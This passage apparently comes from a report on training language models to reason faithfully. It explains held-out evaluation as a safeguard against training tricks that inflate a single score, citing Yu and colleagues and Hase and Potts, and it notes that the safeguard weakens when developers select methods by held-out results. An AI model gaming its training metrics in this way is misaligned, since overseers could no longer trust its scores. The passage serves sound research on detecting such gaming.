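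Another safeguard is to judge the model by a test that was not part of its training. Yu and colleagues rewarded sensitivity to shuffling but measured whether the model acknowledged hints, and Hase and Potts kept six cues for testing only. This protects against tricks that improve only one score. The protection weakens if developers try many training methods and keep the one that does best on the separate test, because they are again selecting models by their test scores.
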